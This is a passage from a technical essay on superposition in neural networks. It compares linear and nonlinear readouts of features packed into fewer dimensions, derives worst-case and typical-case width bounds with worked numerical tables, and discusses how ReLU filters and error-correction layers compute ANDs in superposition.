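The tie between the triangle and dropping a feature depends on the exponent in the loss. In the triangle with one active feature, the best readouts are off by one third on each of the three features, so the expected squared error is 3 × 1/9 = ⅓. Dropping a feature instead gives an error of 1 on a third of the inputs and no error on the others, so the expected squared error is also ⅓ × 1 = ⅓. With the fourth power, the triangle's expected loss is 3 × 1/81 = 1/27, nine times less than the loss from dropping a feature. A higher exponent reduces the loss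 from many small errors, such as crosstalk, relative to the loss from a few large ones.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found the same dependence in trained networks. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and a linear decoder, and its task was to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, each nonzero 2% of the time. When trained on squared error, it computed half the outputs perfectly and ignored the other half. With every loss exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100 outputs.

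The d/m limit predicts the squared-error result. The ReLUs in this network come before the 50 hidden numbers, and only a linear map comes after those numbers, so the total squared error is at least 50 times the variance of one output. Getting half of the outputs right and setting the rest to zero comes within 1% of that minimum, so sharing neurons could hardly have reduced the error.

Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with twice as many features as neurons, at widths from 50 to 400, using either squared error or the fourth power of the error as the loss. They calculated how many features can be active at once before some feature can no longer be detected by thresholding any linear score. After training on squared error, the limit was at most one active feature. After training on the fourth power, it was 4 at width 50 and 10 at width 400.

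The loss can also contain a nonlinear step. Language models train on cross-entropy, which depends on the logits only through the softmax. Linda and Phil's linear autoencoders learned clearly separated, overlapping directions when trained on cross-entropy with one active feature. When directions of equal length are spread around a circle, each feature's dot product with its own direction is larger than with any other. The logits do not have to equal the feature values, so scaling them all up can bring the softmax probability of the active feature as close to 1 as needed. These experiments used at most five features in two dimensions, so they are weak evidence of how strongly the effect shapes a language model, but they show that superposition can be worthwhile with a linear readout if the training loss is not squared error.

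### Two features on one axis

The smallest example of a nonlinear readout has two features, z₁ and z₂, and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so the activation is x = z₁ − z₂. It is 1 if only the first feature is active, −1 if only the second is active, and 0 if neither or both are.

Shi and colleagues use this example to compare decoders. The best linear readout of feature 1 is p + x/2. It explains half of the feature's variance, because half of the variance of x comes from z₂. This equals the limit d/m = ½ at every p. When p is 0.01, the readout of feature 1 is 0.51 if only feature 1 is active and −0.49 if only feature 2 is active. The second value is pure crosstalk, and it occurs as often as the signal.

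With a ReLU, the estimate of feature 1 is ReLU(x) and the estimate of feature 2 is ReLU(−x). Both estimates are correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². A threshold works equally well, where feature 1 counts as active if x is above ½ and feature 2 counts as active if x is below −½.

| p | Variance explained by best linear readout | Variance explained by ReLU readout | Inputs with an error after the ReLU |
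|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 89% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% | 0.01% |

The ReLU readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is more than the linear readout explains when p is below one third. Below that threshold, storing both features is also better than storing one exactly and always guessing the average for the other. Whether superposition helps with a ReLU readout therefore depends on sparsity, which had no effect on the linear limit.

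Plotting the estimate of feature 1 against the estimate of feature 2 shows why one ReLU is enough to get around the rank argument. The three common cases are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). As x varies, a pair of linear readouts can only trace a straight line, which cannot pass through all three points. The pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) traces a line with a right-angled bend at the origin, which does pass through all three. It misses the fourth point, (1, 1), which no decoder can reach reliably because x is 0 both when neither feature is active and when both are.

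### 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions

The same contrast appears at a size closer to that of a language model. Let d be 4,096 and m be 100,000, with 50 features active at value 1 and the rest at 0. Each feature has a random representation direction of length 1. Vompa analyses this setting, where each readout is a dot product with the feature's own direction.

By the same calculation as for 16 features in 512 dimensions, the crosstalk on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(50/4,096), or 0.11. That is small compared with an active feature's signal of 1, but the 99,950 inactive features have an average squared error of 0.0122 each, for a total of 1,220. The active features add only 0.6. Guessing that every feature is 0 gives a total squared error of 50.

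Shrinking all the readouts removes most of the excess error. The best scaling factor, 0.039, lowers the error from about 1,221 to 48.0, slightly better than guessing zero. No linear readout can get below 47.9, because it can explain at most 4,096/100,000 of the variance, or about 4%.

Nonlinear steps applied to the same dot products do far better. One option is a threshold that outputs 1 for every readout above 0.5 and 0 for the others. An inactive feature crosses it only if its crosstalk exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. If the crosstalk follows a normal distribution, the probability of this is about 3 in a million, which gives about 0.3 false positives per input across 99,950 inactive features. The threshold misses an active feature on about one input in 8,000. Another option is to subtract 0.5 from each readout, apply a ReLU and double the result, which gives graded values instead of only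 0 or 1.

| Estimate of all 100,000 features | Total squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with own direction | 1,221 | Far below zero |
| Always 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Own direction, multiplied by 0.039 | 48.0 | 3.9% |
| Best linear readout | 47.9 | 4.1% |
| Own direction, minus 0.5, ReLU, doubled | 2.4 | 95% |
| Own direction, threshold at 0.5 | 0.3 | 99.4% |

A threshold above 0.5 works better because inactive features outnumber active ones by about 2,000 to 1. At 0.6, false positives fall to about 0.003 per input and misses rise to about 0.006, for a total of roughly one error in every 110 inputs.

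These error rates depend on the normal approximation being accurate far out in the tail. Vompa tested it in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting, and found that it closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare. The example is larger than those simulations, and its random directions and evenly mixed features are idealisations. It also averages over random sets of active features, whereas the worst-case bound of Garg and colleagues covers every possible set of 50 and is much more demanding.

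The threshold also relies on a gap between the values of inactive features, near 0, and active features, near 1. An active feature with value 0.3 would usually fall below 0.5, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 to catch it would produce about 3,500 false positives per input. Borobia and colleagues likewise need a minimum value for active features in their analysis of detection, because there is no clear boundary between present and absent if a feature's value can be arbitrarily close to 0.

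With such a gap, detection can succeed even when reconstruction fails. Borobia and colleagues point out that a threshold on linear scores can identify the active features exactly, even though the scores themselves cannot all be exact. In the example, a feature is active on only one input in 2,000, so its variance is 0.0005. Always guessing "absent" therefore gives a small squared error, much smaller than the crosstalk variance of 0.0122 that comes with using the score. Yet on the rare input where the feature is active, its score is nine standard deviations above the crosstalk. A neuron that reads this one score and then applies an activation function can use it with very few mistakes. A linear layer that passes on all 100,000 scores at full strength transmits about 24 times as much squared error as signal.

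## How many superposed features a linear readout can recover

In the example with 100,000 features, applying a threshold to poor linear estimates gave nearly perfect detection. That calculation covered one width and random sets of active features. In general, the number of dimensions that m features need if k of them can be active at once depends on the decoder, and just as much on whether the decoder must succeed for every possible set of active features or only for almost all of them.

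### Every set of active features

Garg and colleagues study the strict version, in which every readout must be within ε of the feature's true value on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that some choice of representation and readout directions achieves this with d on the order of k² log m, and that d must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). Apart from logarithmic factors, the required d grows with the square of k.

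The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions, and each feature's representation direction doubles as its readout direction:

1. Set each of a direction's d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. Every direction then has length 1.
2. The overlap of two such directions is the average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2).
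3. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of features. If d is larger than 4 ln m/μ², where ln is the natural logarithm, the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below 1. At least one choice of directions therefore keeps every overlap within μ.
4. At most k features contribute crosstalk to a readout. With μ = ε/k, their total stays within ε even if all the contributions have the same sign.

This gives d = 4k² ln m/ε². The k is squared because the overlaps must shrink in proportion to 1/k, but random overlaps shrink only in proportion to 1/√d.

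For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, which is why Garg and colleagues regard the result as support for superposition. But the exponent falls quickly as k increases. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.5, the construction is guaranteed to work for about 2 trillion features if at most 3 are active, 8.9 million if at most 4 are, and 28,000 if at most 5 are. With 6 active features, the number drops to about 1,200, fewer than the 4,096 that would fit if each feature had its own dimension.

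The proof that nearly as many dimensions are necessary has to cover every choice of readout directions, so showing that some representation directions must lie close together is not enough. Garg and colleagues instead assume that some choice of directions meets the requirement and study the m-by-m matrix of overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ, whose rank is at most d.

1. Each diagonal entry is within ε of 1, because feature i must read correctly when it is active alone.
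2. No row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size. At least k of them would have the same sign, and activating those k features would put the readout off by more than ε.
3. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair with an overlap larger than ε/k.
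4. Draw a graph that connects all such pairs. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, gives the smallest number of connections for which every group of a given size contains at least one. Here that number is 2km, so some row has at least 2k large entries, which contradicts step 2.

Alon's theorem alone guarantees only one bad pair, which gives a bound that does not grow with k. Turán's theorem shows that many bad pairs share a single readout.

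The lower bound requires ε to be larger than √(5k³/m), a condition that matters for practical sizes. With a tolerance of 0.5, m must exceed 20k³, which is 20,000 for k = 10 and 20 million for k = 100. Shi and colleagues restate the bound for ε below ½ and for k up to the order of log m.

### The best readout direction

The random construction reads each feature along its own representation direction, but nothing in the problem requires this. Garg and colleagues show how far apart the two directions can be. Start with nearly orthogonal directions cᵢ of length 1 and add two unit vectors, p and q, at right angles to each other and to all the cᵢ. Then set

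aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq

Every overlap bᵢ·aⱼ equals cᵢ·cⱼ, so the crosstalk is no worse than before. (In their version, p and q are only nearly orthogonal to the rest, which adds a little crosstalk.) With λ = 3, any two representation directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature's representation and readout directions have a cosine of only 0.1. Someone who measured only the angles between representation directions would expect severe crosstalk, but the readouts have almost none.

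This bears on how researchers interpret sparse autoencoders. A feature's encoder weights act as a readout direction and its decoder weights as a representation direction. The two directions often differ, and it has been unclear which is the feature's "true" direction. In Garg and colleagues' account, a feature has both. The two can differ greatly only if the vectors are long. Those in the example have length √10, and if no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two directions is at least (1 − ε)/γ².

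In practice the representation directions are given, and the task is to find the best readout for them. Borobia and colleagues choose bᵢ to minimise the sum of squared overlaps with all the other features, Σ(j≠i) (bᵢ·aⱼ)², while keeping bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 so that the feature reads at its correct strength. Let S be the d-by-d matrix

S = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + … + aₘaₘᵀ

which mathematicians call the frame operator. It is large along directions that many features share. The best readout is

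bᵢ = S⁻¹aᵢ/hᵢ, where hᵢ = aᵢ·S⁻¹aᵢ

The number hᵢ is the feature's leverage, which appeared earlier as the share of its variance that a linear readout can explain. The sum of squares over all features, including feature i, is bᵢ·Sbᵢ, and its minimum is 1/hᵢ. Feature i contributes 1 to that sum, so the remaining crosstalk is 1/hᵢ − 1. This is 0 for a feature with leverage 1 and 99 for a feature with leverage 0.01. Borobia and colleagues note that the optimisation is old. Radar and sonar engineers use it to listen in one direction while suppressing signals from the others.

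Multiplying by S⁻¹ turns the readout away from directions that many features share. For "cat" and "happy", represented by (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives "cat" the readout direction (1, −0.75), with a leverage of 1. In the construction with p and q, the multiplication removes almost all of p from the readout. In the triangle, S is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so each feature's best readout direction is its own representation direction. The leverage is ⅔ and the remaining crosstalk is ½, from two overlaps of −½.

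Random directions behave like the triangle when m is much larger than d. The leverages always sum to d, so a million features in 4,096 dimensions have an average leverage of 0.0041, and even the best linear readout leaves an average crosstalk of at least 243. Reading each feature along its own direction leaves about 244. The best readout improves on this very little when features are spread evenly, but a lot when they share directions in a systematic way.

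Shi and colleagues find that, for evenly spread directions, the best linear readout has m/d times less total squared error than readouts along the features' own directions. This does not contradict the previous point, because the gain comes entirely from changing the readout's length. The readout that minimises squared error is S⁻¹aᵢ, without the division by hᵢ, and for evenly spread directions this equals aᵢ multiplied by d/m. The shorter readout has lower squared error, but the feature is no easier to detect because the signal and the crosstalk shrink by the same factor.

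### Why a threshold does not help in the worst case

Even with a bias and an activation function, a neuron still needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues show this for features that are either 0 or 1, requiring only that a neuron's output be positive exactly when its feature is active. This is a much weaker requirement than recovering an accurate value.

Functions such as ReLU are monotone, meaning that a larger dot product never gives a smaller output. So if a neuron separates the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, a threshold on its dot product separates them too. The earlier obstacle still applies to that threshold. If the readout is scaled so that the feature reads 1 when it is active alone, the threshold must lie between 0, the reading for an empty input, and 1. If k other features each add more than 1/k, they push the reading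 above the threshold even when the feature is absent. Negative contributions can pull the reading below the threshold when the feature is present.

Leverage gives a similar limit with an explicit number. Borobia and colleagues show that the other features can reproduce the direction of a feature with low leverage h, using small weights whose squares sum to h/(1 − h). If the absolute values of these weights sum to at most k − 1, then some average of inputs that contain the feature produces the same activation vector as some average of inputs that don't, with at most k active features in every input. A linear score of an average is the average of the scores, so the scores with the feature cannot all be higher than the scores without it, and every threshold misclassifies at least one input.

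The sizes of the weights add up to at most √((m − 1)h/(1 − h)), and at least one feature has a leverage no higher than the average, d/m. So when m is much larger than both d and k², a threshold can work on every set only if d is at least about (k − 1)², however the features are arranged. This bound lacks the logarithmic factor in Garg and colleagues' bound, but it has no unknown constant and holds for k = 100.

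The worst-case limit is consistent with the example in which a threshold cut the total squared error from 1,221 to 0.3. The limit concerns the order of the scores. If an input without the feature scores higher than an input with it, no increasing function of the score can correct their order. Such reversals are rare on typical inputs. The large error in the example came from many small readings on inactive features, which a threshold can set to zero without losing the active ones.

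### Decoding all the features together

A threshold handles one score at a time, whereas compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing developed in the mid-2000s, decodes all the features jointly. Its best-known decoder, basis pursuit, uses the representation directions of all the features. Among all the lists of feature values that would produce a given activation vector x, it selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Garg and colleagues recount classical theorems guaranteeing that, with suitable directions, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for basis pursuit to recover exactly every input with at most k active features. Random directions are suitable with high probability.

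This guarantee and the k² bound for linear readouts both cover every set of active features, so the improvement comes from the decoder. A linear readout applies the same weights whatever else is active, whereas a joint decoder can attribute a reading to crosstalk from other features. For example, if "December" and "snow" already account for the reading on "Christmas", the joint decoder can leave "Christmas" out.

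Joint decoding still requires that no two permitted inputs produce the same activations. The usual sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires every combination of up to 2k features to have roughly the length it would have if their directions were orthogonal. Two different inputs with up to k active features each can differ in at most 2k features, so this condition ensures that they produce different activations. The triangle violates the condition when two features can be active, because its three directions sum to zero. Features 1 and 2 at value 1 then produce the same activations as feature 3 at value −1.

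The quantity k log(m/k) is roughly the amount of information needed to specify which k of the m features are active. For 100 out of a million, that is about 1,470 bits. The drawback of basis pursuit is that it has to solve a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas an MLP layer has a single round of dot products and activation functions.

### Random directions and one set at a time

Vompa keeps the linear readout and gives up the demand that it work for every set. Choose which k features are active, with any values between −1 and 1, and then draw all m directions at random. If each readout uses its feature's own direction, the probability that any of the m readouts is off by ε or more is at most 2m exp(−dε²/2k). This probability is no larger than δ if

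d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For fixed ε and δ, this is on the order of k log m, so it grows in proportion to k rather than k². Vompa's full theorem also allows for random noise in the activations, which uses up part of the permitted error.

Both this proof and the construction by Garg and colleagues start from random directions, but they add up the k contributions to crosstalk differently. Garg and colleagues have to allow for all k having the same sign, so each overlap can be at most ε/k. In Vompa's setting the signs are random and the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is about √k times a single overlap, so the overlaps only have to shrink in proportion to 1/√k.

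The cancellation is reliable because the active set is chosen before the directions. For any one set, a draw of directions is very unlikely to fail. But there are about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100 features out of a million, and a single draw can work for nearly all of them and still fail for some. To extend Vompa's argument to every set at once, the probability of failure on one set would have to be smaller than 1 divided by the number of sets. The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k log(m/k), so the exponent dε²/2k would have to exceed it, and d would again have to grow with k².

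Sets of active features that make a linear readout fail are easy to construct. If a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, activating about 15 of them can raise an inactive feature's readout to 1, the value it would have if it were active. These 15 are the features whose directions overlap most with its own. Fifteen features picked at random would typically move the readout by only 0.06.

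Borobia and colleagues warn that a probability taken jointly over directions and active features doesn't transfer directly to a trained model, which has one fixed set of directions. A joint failure probability of 1% does imply that at most one in ten random draws of directions can fail on more than 10% of the sets of active features. But training determines a language model's directions, and the text determines which features occur together. Training could reduce the overlap between features that often occur together, or increase it, as with "December" and "Christmas". The theorem doesn't identify which sets a given model handles badly.

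Vompa also states that a threshold can pick out the active features only if every inactive feature has a lower readout than every active one. If every error is below ε, active values of at least 2ε are enough to guarantee this. For features that are either 0 or 1, ε can therefore be as large as 0.5. If active values can be as low as 0.3 while others reach 1, ε can be at most 0.15, and the formula requires 11 times as many dimensions.

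For a million features with 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. As in the example with 100,000 features, a threshold can identify the active features even though the readouts have a large total squared error. Borobia and colleagues prove this more generally for d² features with random directions in d dimensions. A threshold recovers almost every random set of active features, up to a set size on the order of d/log d. But when k features are active, linear readouts that give each feature its correct strength have an average squared error per feature of at least about k/(2d).

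### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) illustrates the gap between linear and nonlinear recovery with an example of a million features, 100 of them active. It gives the required number of dimensions as about 920 for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery, and notes that a typical transformer width of 4,096 is well above the first figure and far below the second.

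The two figures are k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), with the unknown constants in the theorems set to one. The theorems only determine how the required width grows, so the real widths could be several times larger or smaller. The lower bound for linear readouts does not apply at k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, because it requires an error tolerance above 2.24, while always answering 0 is never off by more than 1. The table compares these figures with others for the same million features.

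| Requirement | Source of the figure | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recovery, every set | k ln(m/k), constant set to one | 920 |
| Linear readout, every set | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), constant set to one | 20,000 |
| Linear readout, every set | k² ln m, constant set to one | 138,000 |
| Linear readout within 0.5, every set: sufficient | Construction by Garg and colleagues, actual constant | 2.2 million |
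| Threshold on a linear score, every set: necessary | Leverage bound from Borobia and colleagues | 9,706 |
| Linear readout within 0.5, one fixed set, 99% of random draws: sufficient | Vompa's formula | 15,300 |

With its actual constant, the construction by Garg and colleagues requires more dimensions than there are features, so it is useless at this size. The leverage bound shows that a million features need at least 9,706 dimensions for thresholds to recover every set of up to 100 active features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues are therefore right that 4,096 dimensions are too few for linear recovery in the worst case, although their arithmetic does not prove it.

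The same two results bound the number of active features that 4,096 dimensions can handle in the worst case. The random construction works for any 4 active features out of a million. By the leverage bound, every arrangement fails on some set of at most 66 active features, so the true limit is between 4 and 65.

The outcome is very different for typical sets. If the million features have random unit directions in 4,096 dimensions and a random 100 of them are active at value 1, the crosstalk on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.156. The next table shows the average number of mistakes a threshold makes per input, calculated with the normal approximation.

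| Threshold | Inactive features above it | Active features below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 61 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 |

A threshold of 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which would be ample for a single feature. But with almost a million inactive features, about 690 of them exceed it, and only one in eight of the features above the threshold is active. At a threshold of 0.7, about 4 inactive features exceed it and about 3% of the active ones fall below it, so roughly 97 of the 101 features above the threshold are active. The best linear estimate of the same features can explain only 0.4% of their variance.

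Vompa's guarantee needs nearly four times this width because it is stricter, requiring all million readouts to be off by less than 0.5 on 99% of draws. The table allows a few mistakes, with the threshold set where the two kinds of mistake roughly balance. The guarantee is also somewhat conservative, since the normal approximation gives a width of about 13,100 for the same 99%.

The 4,096-dimension case is close to the point where detection breaks down. Doubling the width to 8,192 reduces mistakes at a threshold of 0.6 to about one in every 24 inputs. Doubling the number of active features to 200 instead leaves no good threshold. At 0.9, about 23 inactive features still exceed the threshold and a third of the active ones fall below it. Doubling the total number of features to two million has a much smaller effect. At a threshold of 0.7, it raises false positives from about 4 to about 7 and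 leaves the number of missed features unchanged.

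## How nonlinear layers remove crosstalk

A threshold can pick out the active features from contaminated readings, but a network must also compute new features from the old ones, write them back in superposition, and repeat this over dozens of layers, usually with fewer neurons than features.

### A ReLU with a negative bias

Suppose 2,000 features have random directions of length 1 in 512 dimensions, and 16 of the features are active at value 1. One neuron per feature takes the dot product of the input with that feature's direction, adds a bias of −t and applies a ReLU. Crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.18. With no bias, the ReLU sets negative crosstalk on inactive features to zero and lets positive crosstalk through. A negative bias also removes positive crosstalk up to t, but it lowers the output for every active feature by t, which is called shrinkage. The table gives the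 total squared error per input, using the normal approximation.

| Readout | Error on inactive features | Error on active features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 62.0 | 0.5 | 62.5 |
| ReLU, no bias | 31.0 | 0.5 | 31.5 |
| ReLU, bias −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| ReLU, bias −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| ReLU, bias −0.5 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A later layer can scale the outputs back up, but this gives the correct result for only one feature value. With a bias of −0.5, doubling the output restores features at value 1 and lowers the total error to 2.0, but a feature at value 0.6 is then read out as 0.2.

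A single ReLU also leaves the crosstalk on active features in place, because its slope is 1 wherever its output is positive. Two ReLUs can form a step that is flat at both ends:

3 × [ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)]

This gives 0 for every reading below ⅓ and 1 for every reading above ⅔, so it removes crosstalk from both inactive and active features. It suits features that are either on or off, since it turns a true value of 0.3 into 0 and a true value of 0.8 into 1.

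All of these filters fail when several overlapping features are active together. Suppose an inactive feature has an overlap of 0.15 with each of five others. If one of the five is active, a bias of −0.2 removes the crosstalk. If two are active, the reading is 0.3, and 0.1 remains after the bias. If all five are active, the reading is 0.75 and the step function outputs 1. The neuron receives only the total, which could equally have come from the feature itself being active.

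In the triangle of three features in a plane, when two features are active at value 1, the readout for each is only ½, and a bias of −0.2 lowers it to 0.3. When all three are active at the same value, they cancel, and Shi and colleagues note that the error then grows without limit as that value rises.

### Smooth and gated activations

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Near zero, GELU is almost linear with a slope of ½, so it filters out crosstalk well only if its inputs are large enough. With crosstalk between −0.1 and 0.1 and a bias of −0.3, the inputs for an inactive feature lie between −0.4 and −0.2. A ReLU outputs 0 over this whole range, but the output of GELU varies by 0.054, while an active feature gives 0.53. If the input weights and bias are ten times larger, the crosstalk varies the output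 by 0.045 and an active feature gives 7, so a network with GELU can approximate the ReLU filter by using larger weights.

In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two dot products, which suppresses small crosstalk even without a bias. If crosstalk gives an inactive feature a reading of 0.1 in both, the product is only 0.01. Multiplication enlarges the error for an active feature. If its true value is 1 and both readings are 1.1, the product is 1.21, so a 10% error becomes 21%. If some other feature opens the gate, crosstalk in the other dot product passes through in full. The gate's activation function changes the exact numbers, but the overall pattern stays the same.

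The choice of activation function matters less for how the required width grows. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove lower bounds on network size that hold for every activation function, and their ReLU networks come close to those bounds. For the tasks they study, another activation function therefore could not make the network much smaller.

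### Why depth makes filtering necessary

A feature can stay in the residual stream without being rewritten at each layer, because later layers only add to the stream. Crosstalk carries from layer to layer when layers read features and write outputs based on them. A linear layer that does this also writes the crosstalk, as if thousands of inactive features were slightly active.

Suppose that each layer reads the same 2,000 features in 512 dimensions, with only 4 active, and writes the readings along a new set of random directions. The standard deviation of the crosstalk is 0.09 in the first reading, 0.21 in the second, 0.48 in the third and 1.08 in the fourth, which is more than the signal.

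If each layer instead applies a threshold at ½ and writes only 0s and 1s, the error doesn't build up. Crosstalk has to exceed 5.7 standard deviations to cause a mistake. At each layer, this happens on about one input in 65,000, so after 100 layers, about one input in 650 has had a mistake.

Errors also add up in a residual stream even when they aren't copied. If each of 48 layers adds an independent error of 0.05 to a readout, the total is typically about 0.35. The total grows with the square root of the depth, much more slowly than in the chain of copies, but it is enough to exceed a low threshold.

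The filter in this example needs 2,000 neurons, one per feature. An MLP with four neurons per dimension would have enough, with 2,048. With 20,000 features in the same space, the features, which already share dimensions in storage, would also have to share neurons during the computation.

### Computing every pairwise AND

The AND of two on/off features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it for inputs x₁ and x₂ as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If a network reads x₁ and x₂ from a superposed code, their sum is 0, 1 or 2 plus crosstalk, and the neuron must distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 1 despite the crosstalk.

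*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the width a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of features, when the feature directions are random and each pair has one threshold neuron. For a million features with 100 active, its leading-order formula gives about 27,500 dimensions for every AND to be correct on almost every input if the threshold is halfway between 1 and 2, and 20,600 with the best threshold, about 1.58. The best threshold is above 1.5 because about 100 million pairs have exactly one active member and could give a false positive, while fewer than 5,000 have two and could give a false negative. The same formula gives about 6,900 dimensions for reading the features themselves, so in this setting ANDs need three times the width.

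Li and colleagues also show that making the *expected number* of errors vanish takes more width, about 21,500 dimensions with the best threshold for that criterion. The ANDs share readings, so one very bad reading can cause errors in many of them at once. Inputs that produce such a reading are rare, but they raise the average number of errors.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, compute all the pairwise ANDs with far fewer neurons than pairs. They ask that every AND be ε-linearly represented, which is their term for the linear accessibility of on/off features. Their construction is simplest when the inputs are not yet in superposition:

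1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. Its ReLU then outputs 0 unless at least two features in its subset are active.
2. To read the AND of features A and B, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and 40,000 neurons, each connected to a random 5% of the features. About 100 neurons are connected to both feature A and feature B. If both features are active, all 100 output 1. If only A is active, the ReLU sets all 100 outputs to 0. If A and an unrelated feature C are active, the roughly 5 neurons that are also connected to C output 1, but averaging over all 100 reduces the error to 0.05. The same 40,000 neurons can be used in this way for all 499,500 pairs of features.

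For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log m when m is very large. For a million features, however, Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor log⁸ m in the bound is about 25 billion. With any other constants set to one, the bound gives only 20 times fewer neurons than using one for each pair of features.

If the inputs are in superposition, the neurons' input weights must first read each feature from the shared dimensions, which adds crosstalk. The theorem in the main text of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives a width proportional to √m, up to powers of log m, while the abstract gives m^(2/3). The paper also shows that ANDs are readable in networks with random weights, which matters for interpreting probes.

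### Error-correction layers

The readouts of these ANDs are approximate, so feeding them into another such layer would compound the errors, possibly exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It takes features with moderate crosstalk and writes the same features with less:

1. Assign each feature a random set of about √(d/k) of the d neurons, with a random sign for each.
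2. Read every feature linearly and add its reading, with those signs, to the neurons in its set. Without crosstalk, every neuron would now hold a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1.
3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a staircase built from eight ReLUs. This erases any error smaller than ⅓.

The rounding acts on d neurons, although there are m features. Each neuron combines readings from about m/√(kd) features. The errors in these readings have random signs and partly cancel, so if each reading is off by at most ε, the neuron is typically off by at most ε times the square root of the number of features it combines. The error leaving the layer is about √(k/d), up to a logarithmic factor. Correction therefore brings crosstalk back to the level of a fresh superposed code but does not remove it. Borobia and colleagues prove that no linear readout can do much better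 than 1/√d when there are many more features than dimensions, even if only one feature is active.

This also explains how many features the network can handle. For small k, incoming crosstalk is about 1/√d in size, and the sum at each neuron stays small only if m is at most about d^1.5. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a network can imitate any circuit of on/off gates with at most two inputs each, as long as at most k of the m values in each layer of the circuit are 1. For a circuit with L layers, the network needs 2L layers and a width of m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors. The network imitates the circuit correctly on all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs.

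The saving depends strongly on k. A circuit with a million gates per layer and 10 active values needs a width of 10,000 × 100, or one million, so there is no saving even with the logarithmic factors set to one. The constants in the correction layer also matter. If the features have random directions and the error at each neuron must stay below ⅓ by a margin of four standard deviations, the number of features can exceed d only if d is larger than about 20,700k.

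Shi and colleagues describe the circuit result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The appendix gives a fuller argument for the correction layer, but the proof of one lemma about ANDs is still a list of notes, including a reminder to check a bound.

One supporting claim is also wrong as stated. Hänni and colleagues require readouts with a small error, and not just features that a threshold can separate, because they say no MLP layer can make the AND of two merely separable features separable. Their example uses points in a square, with the features "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive". But three ReLUs can compute the smaller of the two coordinates:

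ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This is positive exactly when both features are active, so a threshold at 0 separates those inputs from the rest. The example does show the weaker claim that no layer can separate them by a fixed margin, because points on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together. That claim is enough to justify the definition.

In these networks, each layer's output replaces its input. A transformer's MLP instead adds its output to the residual stream, so to correct the stream it would have to write the clean version minus the existing one. If it wrote the clean version itself, the noisy one would remain in the stream too.

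### Thresholding after every stage

Adler and Shavit prevent errors from accumulating by making each stage exact. They assign each feature a random group of neurons and set those neurons to 1 when the feature is active. To read a feature, they average its neurons. An active feature reads about 1 and an inactive one reads close to 0, so a threshold at ½ recovers every value exactly.

To compute an AND, the network sends both inputs to a set of neurons assigned to that output, called an output channel. These neurons receive 2, 1 or 0, plus noise from other channels that share some of them. A bias of −1 and a ReLU turn these values into 1, 0 and 0. The network then averages over the channel, writes the result into a new superposed code and applies a few more steps of bias and ReLU. These steps turn values below ½ into 0 and values near 1 into exactly 1, so the next stage starts without accumulated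 error.

The averaging and rewriting steps are linear, so Adler and Shavit multiply the matrices for these steps together in advance. The finished network therefore never has a layer with one neuron per feature. Output channels work well for inputs that few ANDs use, but when many ANDs use an input, the network needs to give that input a code that all its ANDs share.

| | Hänni and colleagues | Adler and Shavit |
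|---|---|---|
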